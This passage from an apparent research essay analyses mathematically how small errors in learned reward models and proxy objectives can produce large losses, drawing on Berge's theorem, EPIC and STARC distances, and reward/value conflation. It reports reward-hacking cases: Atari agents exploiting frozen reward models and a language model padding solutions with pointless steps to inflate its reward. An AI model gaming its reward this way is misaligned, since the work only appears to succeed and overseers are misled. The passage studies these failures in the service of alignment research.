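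A small enough θ is harmless for any fixed R, but a large enough R is ruinous for any fixed θ above zero. The outcome as AI systems improve therefore depends on whether errors shrink faster than choice sets grow.

A single distant option can cause the failure. Cotrina and colleagues describe a sequence of sets that each contain the numbers from 0 to 1 and one extra number k, which increases without limit. By a standard definition, these sets converge to the numbers from 0 to 1, because the extra option eventually leaves every bounded region. But if θ = 2/k, the extra option has a proxy score just above 2, and the optimizer selects it whenever k exceeds 2. As k increases, θ tends to zero and the loss tends to 1.

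Bounding the proxy isn't enough to solve the problem. If the added term is 2θx/(1 + θx), it never exceeds 2, but for small θ, options with large x still score higher on the proxy than x = 0. If the added term is θx/(1 + x), the error is at most θ everywhere, and x = 0 remains the best choice for any θ below 1. The choice set has no upper limit in either case, but the uniform error tends to zero only in the second.

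A real AI system would have finite matter and energy, so a compact choice set may be a reasonable model even for a superintelligence. Berge's theorem would then apply again, but it would give little reassurance because R could be enormous, which would make the tolerable error tiny. The example also depends on an error that keeps growing as x moves away from familiar values. Whether trained objectives contain such errors is an empirical question.

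### What can replace compactness

*Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) calls compactness the "major limitation" of Berge's theorem. It builds on several extensions by the mathematician Eugene Feinberg and his co-authors, who replace the requirement that choice sets be compact with a condition on the scores.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Berge's Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, introduced this condition for minimization and called it *K-inf-compactness*. For maximizing a continuous score, it requires that whenever parameters θₙ approach θ and the scores of available options xₙ stay above some fixed floor, a subsequence of the xₙ converges to an option in C(θ). This means options can't go off to infinity while still scoring well.

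Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013), in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, then proved the maximum theorem under this condition. The choice sets need only be lower hemicontinuous and no longer have to be compact. The highest score is still continuous and the argmax is still compact and upper hemicontinuous, so the true loss again tends to zero. Feinberg and his coauthors also found that some very general spaces require a slightly stronger condition than the 2012 paper assumed, though the two conditions are equivalent wherever one can measure distances between parameters.

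The proxy e^(−x) + θx fails the test. With θ = 1/n and x = n, its score is e^(−n) + 1, which always exceeds 1, but the options 1, 2, 3, … don't converge.

Checking each objective separately would not be enough, because continuity can fail across a family of objectives that are each well behaved. The 2012 paper cites an example by Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma. In a simple case of the same kind, true utility is −x for x ≥ 0, and the proxy matches it except for a narrow peak at x = 1/θ, where the score is 1. Every proxy eventually falls without limit as x grows, so each has a best option. But as θ shrinks toward 0, that option moves further out with the peak, and the loss from choosing it, 1/θ, grows without limit.

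The dispute is about proxies near the true utility, so continuity at that one point is enough. In *Continuity of Minima*, Feinberg and Kasyanov (2014) compare their condition with a local one by Bonnans and Shapiro and prove a theorem that generalizes both. For maximization, the local condition requires one floor and one compact set that work for every θ close enough to 0. Some options must score above the floor, and every option that does must lie in the set. Under the true utility e^(−x), only the options from 0 to about 0.69 score above a floor of 0.5. Under the proxy with θ = 0.001, all options above 500 do too, and as θ shrinks this second group moves further out but never disappears.

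The replacement condition is natural in many practical problems. *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016) applies the extended theorems to decisions about how much stock to order. Order size may have no fixed limit, but if buying and storing goods costs money, huge orders score badly under any roughly accurate estimate of those costs.

For AI values, the condition would require every objective close enough to the true one to give low scores to extreme options. People who worry about value fragility doubt this. The extended theorems show that continuity doesn't depend on a bounded set of options, but they can't settle the disagreement because they assume the disputed condition.

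## Which measures of error predict the loss

The theorems about stable choice apply only if the error is bounded for every option the optimizer can reach. Sampling can't establish such a bound for a learned objective, because the largest error may be on an option outside the sample. Developers therefore rely on other measures, such as a reward model's average error on test data or the share of pairs it ranks correctly. An optimizer can still select one of the worst options available when its proxy does very well on these measures.

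### A strip that most measures miss

With the moving spike from the discussion of Berge's theorem, the average error can shrink to zero while the loss approaches 1. We can use a similar proxy to compare other measures of error. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the true utility of x be x, so the best option is 1. The proxy equals the true utility except on the strip from 0 to 1/n, where it adds 2. Options in the strip score at least 2 on the proxy and all others score at most 1, so the optimizer picks the highest option in the strip, x = 1/n, and the loss is 1 − 1/n.

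We can describe this proxy's error in at least four ways, drawing options evenly from the whole range:

- The *uniform error* is 2, whatever n is.
- The *average error* is 2 × 1/n = 2/n.
- *Ranking accuracy* is the chance that the proxy puts two randomly drawn options in the right order. It gets the order wrong only when exactly one of them is in the strip, so the accuracy is 1 − (2/n)(1 − 1/n).
- The *angle* treats each objective as a vector with one entry per option. Once each vector has its mean subtracted, the cosine of the angle between them is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With q = (1/n)(1 − 1/n), the cosine here is (1 − 12q)/√(1 + 24q).

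| n | Average error | Ranking accuracy | Angle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 37.6° | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 12.5° | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 99.9998% | 0.4° | 0.999999 |

As the strip narrows, the loss approaches its maximum. Only the uniform error stays large, while the proxy looks increasingly close to perfect by the last three measures.

But none of the four measures distinguishes this strip from a harmless dip. If the proxy instead subtracts 2 on an equally narrow strip in the middle of the range, the uniform and average errors stay the same, and the angle and the ranking accuracy hardly change. Yet the optimizer now picks x = 1 and loses nothing.

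Ranking accuracy can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If every option is worth between 0.99 and 1, a proxy that ranks them in reverse order has an accuracy of zero, but the loss is at most 0.01.

### Why a low average error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove two results that may seem to conflict. Both concern a reward model's expected error over a data distribution, in environments with finitely many states and actions.

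Their first result is for a fixed environment and a fixed data distribution that gives every combination of state and action some probability. For any regret tolerance above zero, some average error above zero is small enough to guarantee regret within that tolerance. Their second result fixes the average error instead. However small that error is, under some data distributions a reward model can achieve it and still lead to a policy with high regret.

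The results are compatible because the safe error depends on the data distribution. A one-step choice shows how. Suppose every option has a probability of at least p in the data. The loss is at most the error on the best option plus the error on the selected one, and each of these errors contributes at least p times its size to the average. Therefore

loss ≤ average error / p.

The loss goes to zero as the average error does, so this is a continuity result. But when p, the probability of the rarest option, is small, the average error must be extremely small too. If p is one in a billion, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires an average error of at most 0.00000000005. A language model that writes replies of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, so p is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No test could confirm an average error small enough for the guarantee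 to apply.

Choosing the data more carefully can't fully solve this. If a prompt has a million possible bad replies, every data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of one in a million or less. A reward model with scores between 0 and 1 could give that reply the top score and every other reply the correct score, and its average error would still be at most one in a million.

Fluri and colleagues prove that these worst-case reward models can exist under data distributions they call realistic, but they don't establish how often training produces one. They find that similar problems remain when developers add a penalty for moving away from a base model. A strict cap on how much more likely any option can become does better, because it limits the expected error after selection to a fixed multiple of the average error.

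### Ignoring differences that change nothing

Comparing scores directly can also make two objectives look further apart than they are, for example when they differ only in scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) that ignores such differences.

Positive scaling and *potential shaping* don't change the EPIC distance between rewards. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot that earns 1 for reaching its charger might get a small bonus for each step towards it and a penalty for each step away. Along any path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) after T steps. The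 first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the robot can't change where it started, so shaping doesn't affect which policy is best.

EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen *coverage distribution* of moves between states. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

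Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward R is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function. K must be large enough that neither the true reward's best policy nor the proxy's makes any move more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. In a finite environment with uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million. If γ is 0.99 and ‖R‖ is 1, the bound is 16 billion times the distance, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 with this K would take a distance of about 0.00000000006.

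Gleave and colleagues also built a reward much like the strip. In their simulated maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matches the true one everywhere except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares it with a reward model they trained by regression on correct reward labels.

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
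|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression model | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Under two of the three coverage distributions, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the regression model did, although it led to far worse behaviour. Random movement rarely reached the mirage and expert movement avoided it, while the mixture visited it often enough to reveal the error.

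The EPIC distance was more informative for ordinary learned rewards. Those with a low distance led to good policies even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's wide coverage is a drawback, because EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops another distance for data that include few of the possible moves, and derives a regret bound for it.

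### A distance that is small exactly when regret is small

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC's regret bound is relative to the wrong quantity, the size of the reward function, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward. They instead measure regret as a share of the difference in reward between those two policies. By this measure, the reversed proxy's regret is 100% for the options worth between 0.99 and 1.

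The better scale depends on the question. A share of the gap is useful for judging how well a proxy distinguishes the available policies, but it is little help in assessing catastrophe unless one also knows how bad the worst available policy is.

STARC distances ignore everything that EPIC ignores, as well as differences that leave the expected reward of each action unchanged. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so every policy earns the same expected total under either scheme. A STARC distance removes such differences, rescales both reward functions to a standard size, and measures how far apart they are.

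Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any given finite environment, the worst-case regret share lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. The worst case is taken over all pairs of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly or as equal. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with such bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also compared EPIC and STARC distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance using the same norms.

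But the constants matter a great deal. Every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards after removing the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies. For a one-step choice, this is the angle from the strip example, and we can work out how the constant grows.

Suppose N options have true utilities spaced evenly from 0 to 1. After both sets of scores have been shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to a length of 1, the vectors differ by at most θ, the angle in radians. If the proxy prefers a worse option, the true gap between the two options can come only from this difference, which contributes at most √2 × θ. The true utilities originally had a length of about √(N/12), so on the original scale

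loss ≤ √(N/12) × √2 × θ = √(N/6) × θ.

A loss of at most 0.1 is therefore guaranteed only if the angle is below about 0.44° with a thousand options, or 0.014° with a million. The same angle gives a weaker guarantee when there are more options, which is why the strip proxy can have an angle of 0.4° and still lead to an almost total loss.

These distances are also hard to apply to real systems. They require the true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. STARC distances can be calculated exactly only in small environments, so larger ones require sampling. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two rewards whose actual distance was 0. They think random noise inflated the estimate. The estimates still ranked the test rewards by similarity in the expected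 order, so they may help compare reward models even when they can't show that one is safe. But if a sample misses a narrow strip, the estimate won't reflect errors there, whichever of these distances is used.

### When to stop optimizing

If developers know a limit on the angle, they can use it to decide how far to optimize. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for this from a geometric picture of policies.

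They represent each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. The lists form a shape with flat sides and corners, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. A policy's expected total reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. Optimization starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the true reward and produce the rise and fall of Goodhart's law.

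Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the current direction of movement makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the movement makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward. The true reward is certain to keep rising only while this is below 90°, which means while

cos φ > sin θ.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the proxy score is rising, as a share of its fastest possible rate. The rule is to stop when this share falls below 17% if θ is 10°, or below 50% if θ is 30°.

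We can apply this to the strip with n = 1,000, where the actual angle is 12.5°. A random option has an expected true utility of 0.5. Optimization at first makes all the better options more likely along with the strip, and expected true utility reaches about 0.87 at the point where the rule would stop it. The highest value on the path is about 0.88, whereas full optimization lowers expected true utility to 0.001.

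Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grids, trees and random environments. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up reward, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, and was smaller when the angle was small.

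The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If developers in the strip example believed that the angle was at most 2°, optimization would continue until almost all the probability was in the strip, and expected true utility would be close to zero. They could easily make this mistake, because if they estimated the angle from 1,000 random options, there would be a 37% chance that none fell in the strip, giving an estimate of 0°.

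### Matching the measure to the optimizer

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 fit the error measure more closely to how a system uses its reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses best-of-n sampling. It uses a *tilted* average of the squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The usual form of such an average is

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × squared error)),

where a larger β means more weight on the largest errors. For the strip with n = 1,000, the result is about 0.004 when β is close to zero, 0.05 at β = 1, 0.69 at β = 2 and 2.6 at β = 5. As β grows further, it approaches 4, the square of the uniform error. The measure can therefore move gradually from the average error, which misses the strip, to the uniform error, which detects it. But estimating it for a large β requires finding the rare large errors, which is the original difficulty.

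Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, remove a harmless part of the error instead. If a reward model scores every answer to a hard question 0.5 too low and every answer to an easy question 0.5 too high, its average error is 0.5, yet it still picks the best answer to each. They therefore subtract the average error for each prompt before measuring what remains. If neither the best policy nor the selected one makes any answer more than C times as likely as it was in the data, a standard argument gives

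loss ≤ 2 × √(C × average squared error that remains).

This suggests training on differences between answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues describe a case where a model trained on individual scores fails, but the loss of one trained on differences shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Training on differences isn't always better, because differences can be harder to estimate precisely.

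Their result is an improvement when C is modest, but it doesn't help with the strip. With 1,000 equally likely options, an optimizer that always picks the same one has a C of 1,000. If one option is overscored by 2, the average squared error is 0.004 and the bound is 2 × √(1,000 × 0.004) = 4, four times the whole range of true utility. Subtracting the average error barely changes the bound.

Ranking accuracy is still the usual test for reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks can mislead because training applies the reward model to the current language model's outputs, which may differ substantially from the benchmark's examples. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy strongly predicts results from best-of-n sampling, but that results from reinforcement learning also depend on whether the reward model and the language model share a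 lineage.

Shang and colleagues tried to correct for some of this by not penalizing a wrong ranking when the reward model scores all the inferior outputs below the language model's current average, because training usually makes such outputs less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this version of accuracy usually predicted improvement better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

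## Small errors in objectives pursued over long horizons

An AI system that runs for years makes a long series of decisions, and its objective may be slightly wrong about each one. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility on every option, then choosing the option it ranks highest loses at most 2ε of true utility compared with the best option. Over a long series of decisions these losses can add up, so even a tiny ε might eventually be ruinous.

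### The bound for repeated decisions

Suppose the true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy's reward is never off by more than ε. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. For any policy, the proxy's total can then differ from the true total by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

We can treat each policy as a single option, so the bound for one decision applies with ε/(1 − γ) in place of ε:

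loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves this bound and shows that the loss can reach it. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2, and the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that total. If γ rises to 0.999, the bound rises to 20 and the largest possible total to 1,000, so a longer horizon alone need not raise the proportional loss.

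Random errors don't cancel out over time, because at each step the optimizer picks the action with the highest proxy score. In one of the paper's examples, each action's proxy score is randomly ε too high or too low, and the expected loss is still a quarter of the bound.

Wrong beliefs about the world can do much more damage over a long horizon than a wrong reward, because an unforeseen breakdown can remove all later rewards, while an error in one step's reward affects only that step. If an agent's predictions at each step give every event a probability within 0.01 of the correct one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the paper's bound on the loss is 99.5 out of a possible 100. The worst-case loss is at least half that bound. For example, an agent might choose a machine that earns 1 per step, believing it never breaks, when it has a 1% chance per step of breaking permanently. The machine's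 true expected total is about 50, while a reliable machine earning 0.99 per step would have brought in 99.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong objective doesn't drift further from the right one, because it judges each rewrite by the objective it already has. But an agent that accepts any plan within 0.01 of the best discounted total might drift, because discounting makes distant damage look small. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 that begins a little over 900 steps from now counts for less than 0.01.

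The 2% figure is the loss as a share of the largest total the reward scale allows. Tětek and colleagues note that one can also compare the loss with the most an agent could attain in its actual situation, which may be far less. If the best policy could earn only 2 out of 100, a loss of 2 would be all of the attainable reward.

### A goal that can only be reached occasionally

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple environment where this happens. Its three states are the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and their true rewards are 0, −1 and a large number M. The instrumental goal is only a means of reaching the terminal goal.

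In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the system can stay or try to move on. Trying to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability p per step. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the system always returns to the common state. A laboratory that occasionally gets the chance to apply for a large grant is in a similar position. Working on the application is a nuisance, winning the grant is worth a lot, and then the laboratory has to wait for the next opportunity.

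The table shows the case where M = 100 and p = 1%, with a proxy that is wrong only about the instrumental goal.

| State | Effect of trying to move on | True reward | Proxy reward | Time spent there under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% chance of reaching the instrumental goal | 0 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Instrumental goal | Reaches the terminal goal | −1 | 5 | 0.98% |
| Terminal goal | Returns to the common state | 100 | 100 | 0.98% |

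The best policy is to always try to move on. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Under the proxy, the same cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. A system that optimizes the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which in the laboratory example means working on the application forever without submitting it. The system's true reward is −1 per step, the worst long-run average any policy can have.

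### An error of 6 where only 2 is at stake

The proxy is off by 6 at one state and right at the other two. The system can collect the reward of 100 only about once every 102 steps, so the best and worst policies differ by just 1.97 per step. The general bound on the loss is the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors, which is 6 per step. No policy can lose that much, so the bound doesn't rule out even the worst policy, although an error of 6 is small compared with a reward of 100.

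A much smaller error is enough, because the proxy's best policy switches as soon as the proxy assigns more than about 0.99 to the instrumental goal, which is an error of 1.99. The loss at that point is 1.97, which almost equals the bound.

To compare this with the earlier 2% figure, we can rescale the true rewards to run from 0 to 1. The best policy then earns only about 0.0195 more per step than the worst. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.02 per step, which covers the whole difference.

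Some proxies this accurate do lose all of it. On the original scale, an ε of 0.01 is an error of 1.01. A proxy with rewards of −1.01 at the common state, 0.01 at the instrumental goal and 98.99 at the terminal goal stays within that limit. Under this proxy, staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.01 per step, more than the full cycle, which earns about −0.02. A 1% error can therefore lose everything that was achievable, even though the loss is at most 2% of the largest possible total. In this environment, an error below about 0.98% of the reward scale would cause no loss, because the best policy wouldn't change. The general bound is much more conservative. It guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the difference between the best and worst policies only if the error is below about 0.1%.

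The horizon also affects which policy the proxy selects. Starting from the instrumental goal, the proxy that pays 5 there gives these discounted totals:

| Discount factor | Staying forever | Always moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 117 |
| 0.96 | 125 | 123 |

An optimizer with a discount factor of 0.95 still behaves correctly, but one with a slightly higher discount factor stays where it is. The proxy's error is the same in both cases. A longer horizon gives the optimizer more time to collect the small reward for staying, so staying becomes worth more than reaching the terminal goal.

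### Confusing reward with value

Developers could easily make the proxy's error. The instrumental goal has a low *reward*, −1, but a high *value*, because the terminal goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state, V\*, as the expected sum of future rewards from that state under the best policy, after subtracting the best average reward from each step. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.1 and the terminal goal about 99.0.

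A proxy reward r′ *conflates* reward r with value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c × r′ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k allow for differences in scale and starting point that don't affect which policy is best. The proxy that pays 5 at the instrumental goal has a β of about 6%. Even by the angle discussed earlier, it looks close to the true reward, only about 3° away.

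The paper's Theorem 1 covers proxies whose degree of conflation is at least some fixed β, however small. If M is large enough and p is small enough, any policy that is optimal for such a proxy earns −1 per step. The proof shows that M above 9/β² and p below β/3 suffice. For a β of 1%, this means M above 90,000 and p below 0.33%.

This doesn't contradict the continuity argument. The theorem implies that any degree of conflation, however small, is ruinous in some environment, but in a given environment a small enough degree is harmless. With M = 100 and p = 1%, the best policy doesn't change until β exceeds about 2%. But to tell whether β is small enough, one must also know how often the system can reach its goal.

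The authors point out that Theorem 1 also applies only to this three-state example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, covers a much wider class of environments, but they leave a more general theorem on the problem of means and ends to future work. They expect similar failures when the system can't visit the high-reward states often but can often visit other states with high value and reward well below average. They also think their exact definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real learned rewards.

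### How reward learning produces the error

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that understood her reason would look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumed she liked vegetables would keep serving them.

A common method of reward learning systematically makes this mistake. People compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the method assumes that their choices depend only on the total reward within each clip. But people also care about the state in which a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore model a person who judges each clip by its total reward plus the value of its final state.

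Their Theorem 2 covers the case where such a person compares single-move clips, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. With unlimited data, the standard method then learns a reward of exactly V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

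Optimizing this learned reward in the three-state environment leads to the worst policy under much weaker conditions than in Theorem 1. With p = 1%, this happens whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

More data wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose. This is another shared flaw that Grace's point about training data doesn't cover. A better model of people's choices might help. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that scores clips by reward plus final value and learns both from the comparisons. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from final value perfectly may be too difficult.

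Developers can also reward progress without creating this problem by basing the bonus on changes in value. This is potential shaping, which doesn't affect EPIC distance. A system that stayed at the instrumental goal would then receive no bonus, because its value wouldn't be changing.

### Stuck at the top of a ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using learned rewards in place of the game score. In some tests, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their actual scores collapsed.

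In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In the 2026 version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests that the model was rewarding a means of reaching the key. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to make the catch.

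These cases match the pattern in the three-state example, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons, so limited human foresight may not explain the errors. Human comparisons did cause a related problem. People seemed to favour clips in which the agent explored in promising directions, which trapped some agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When people or the program kept comparing new clips during training, they could rate clips lower once the agent began to exploit a loophole.

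Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for each reasoning step that looked correct. The model learned to add short, pointless steps, some containing only one word or an emoji. In one solution, the pointless steps shown in the paper scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total reward was about 146. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

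*Stop Summation* (2025) reports another case, "only thinking, not solving", in which a model learned to produce steps that resembled thinking without working out the answer. To prevent this, it proposes judging a chain of reasoning by its worst step instead of adding up the scores of all the steps, so that extra steps can't make up for a bad one.

Gao and colleagues fixed their version of the problem by limiting the total reward. One method caps the score for each step and then subtracts the cap, so no step can earn a positive reward. The other uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so repeating similar steps earns almost nothing. Both made training more stable.

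## Misweighting an attribute compared with leaving it out

An objective can give a whole attribute, such as health or variety, the wrong weight or leave it out altogether. Either way, it assigns the wrong value to every option in which that attribute changes. In all the best-known examples of fragile value, the objective leaves an attribute out.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to acquire boredom on its own. He thinks most agents that want good experiences would try new ones only as much as was efficient for learning what is available, then repeat the best one they had found. He also imagines a mind that values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend,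 but doesn't care whether it has done so. Another mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious of them or enjoys them, though he isn't sure this is possible.

Grace replies that these examples show only that value is lost when a component is set to zero. She finds "fragile" an odd word for this, and thinks the result implies little about smaller errors, which are the kind she expects from a system that learns to imitate something from a lot of data. Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly different.

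An attribute's weight can shrink gradually to zero, which amounts to leaving the attribute out. If leaving it out is ruinous, a weight just above zero may be ruinous too, so it matters how far the weight can fall before the loss becomes serious.

### Four goods and one budget

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 1 among four goods, such as health, friendship, knowledge and variety. It spends xᵢ on good i, and the true utility is

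U = α₁ log x₁ + α₂ log x₂ + α₃ log x₃ + α₄ log x₄,

where each weight αᵢ is 0.25. With a logarithm, every doubling of the spending on a good adds the same amount of utility.

The proxy has the same form but uses weights βᵢ, which also add up to 1. A little extra spending on good i raises the proxy score at a rate of βᵢ/xᵢ. At the best allocation this rate must be the same for all four goods, since otherwise the AI could gain by moving money from one to another. Spending is therefore proportional to the weights, and because both add up to 1, the AI spends exactly βᵢ on good i. With the right weights it would have spent αᵢ, so

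loss = Σ αᵢ log αᵢ − Σ αᵢ log βᵢ = Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ/βᵢ).

This is KL(α‖β), the KL divergence with weights in place of probabilities.

We can express the loss as a budget cut. Multiplying the budget by c adds log c to the best achievable utility, so a loss of L does as much harm as multiplying the budget by e^(−L) and spending what remains optimally.

| Proxy's weights | Loss in utility | Share of the budget's worth lost |
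|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 0.125 on one good, the rest shared equally | 0.058 | 6% |
| 0.01 on one good, the rest shared equally | 0.60 | 45% |
| One millionth on one good, the rest shared equally | 2.89 | 94% |
| Zero on one good, the rest shared equally | Unlimited | All of it |

Near the right weights, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, as it is for a single smooth peak. Halving the first proxy's errors, so that its weights were 0.275 and 0.225 instead of 0.30 and 0.20, would reduce the loss from 1% to about 0.25%. Even halving the weight on one good produces a loss of only 6%.

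The budget's worth also falls gradually at smaller weights. Once the weight on one good is small, reducing it by another factor of 16 halves the remaining worth. This supports Grace's distinction, since slight misweighting loses little value even when omission loses all of it. But a small weight can still do serious damage. A proxy that gives one good a weight of 0.01 wastes almost half the budget, even though it includes all four goods.

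### The same formula in betting

Gamblers face the same problem when they divide their money among horses. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed how a gambler can use information about the outcome to make capital grow exponentially, and how the maximum growth rate depends on that information. If horse i wins with probability pᵢ and the gambler bets a fraction bᵢ of the capital on it, the long-run growth rate is highest when each bᵢ equals pᵢ. Any other bets lower it by KL(p‖b).

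Lecture slides by Verkes, in *Gambling*, which draw on an example from the textbook by Cover and Thomas (1991), *Elements of Information Theory*, give the growth rate as

KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖b),

where r contains the probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds, if those odds are fair for some set of probabilities. The gambler's capital therefore grows only if the bets are closer to the true probabilities than the odds are.

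With four evenly matched horses and correct odds, the first term is zero. A gambler who bets 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 loses about 1% of the capital per race in the long run. A gambler who bets nothing on the fourth horse does well until it wins, then loses everything. Betting nothing on a horse corresponds to leaving out an attribute, and it is ruinous even if that horse wins very rarely.

### When an omission counts as a small error

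The loss depends on the ratio between the true weight and the proxy's weight. An error of 0.05 is minor when the true weight is 0.25, but it can remove an attribute whose true weight is 0.05. If human values include hundreds of attributes with small weights, a proxy could omit one and still be very close to the right weights overall.

Suppose utility is logarithmic, the fourth good's true weight is only 0.001, and the other three goods share the rest equally. A proxy that gives the fourth good a weight of one in a trillion, a billion times too small, causes a loss equivalent to losing only about 2% of the budget, while a proxy that gives it zero weight causes an unlimited loss. Two almost identical proxies can therefore lead to very different outcomes, and even a tiny positive weight prevents nearly all of the loss.

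That protection depends on the AI being able to divide its spending as finely as it likes. If the smallest useful amount of a good costs a billionth of the budget, spending a trillionth on it achieves nothing, and a tiny weight has the same effect as leaving the good out of the objective.

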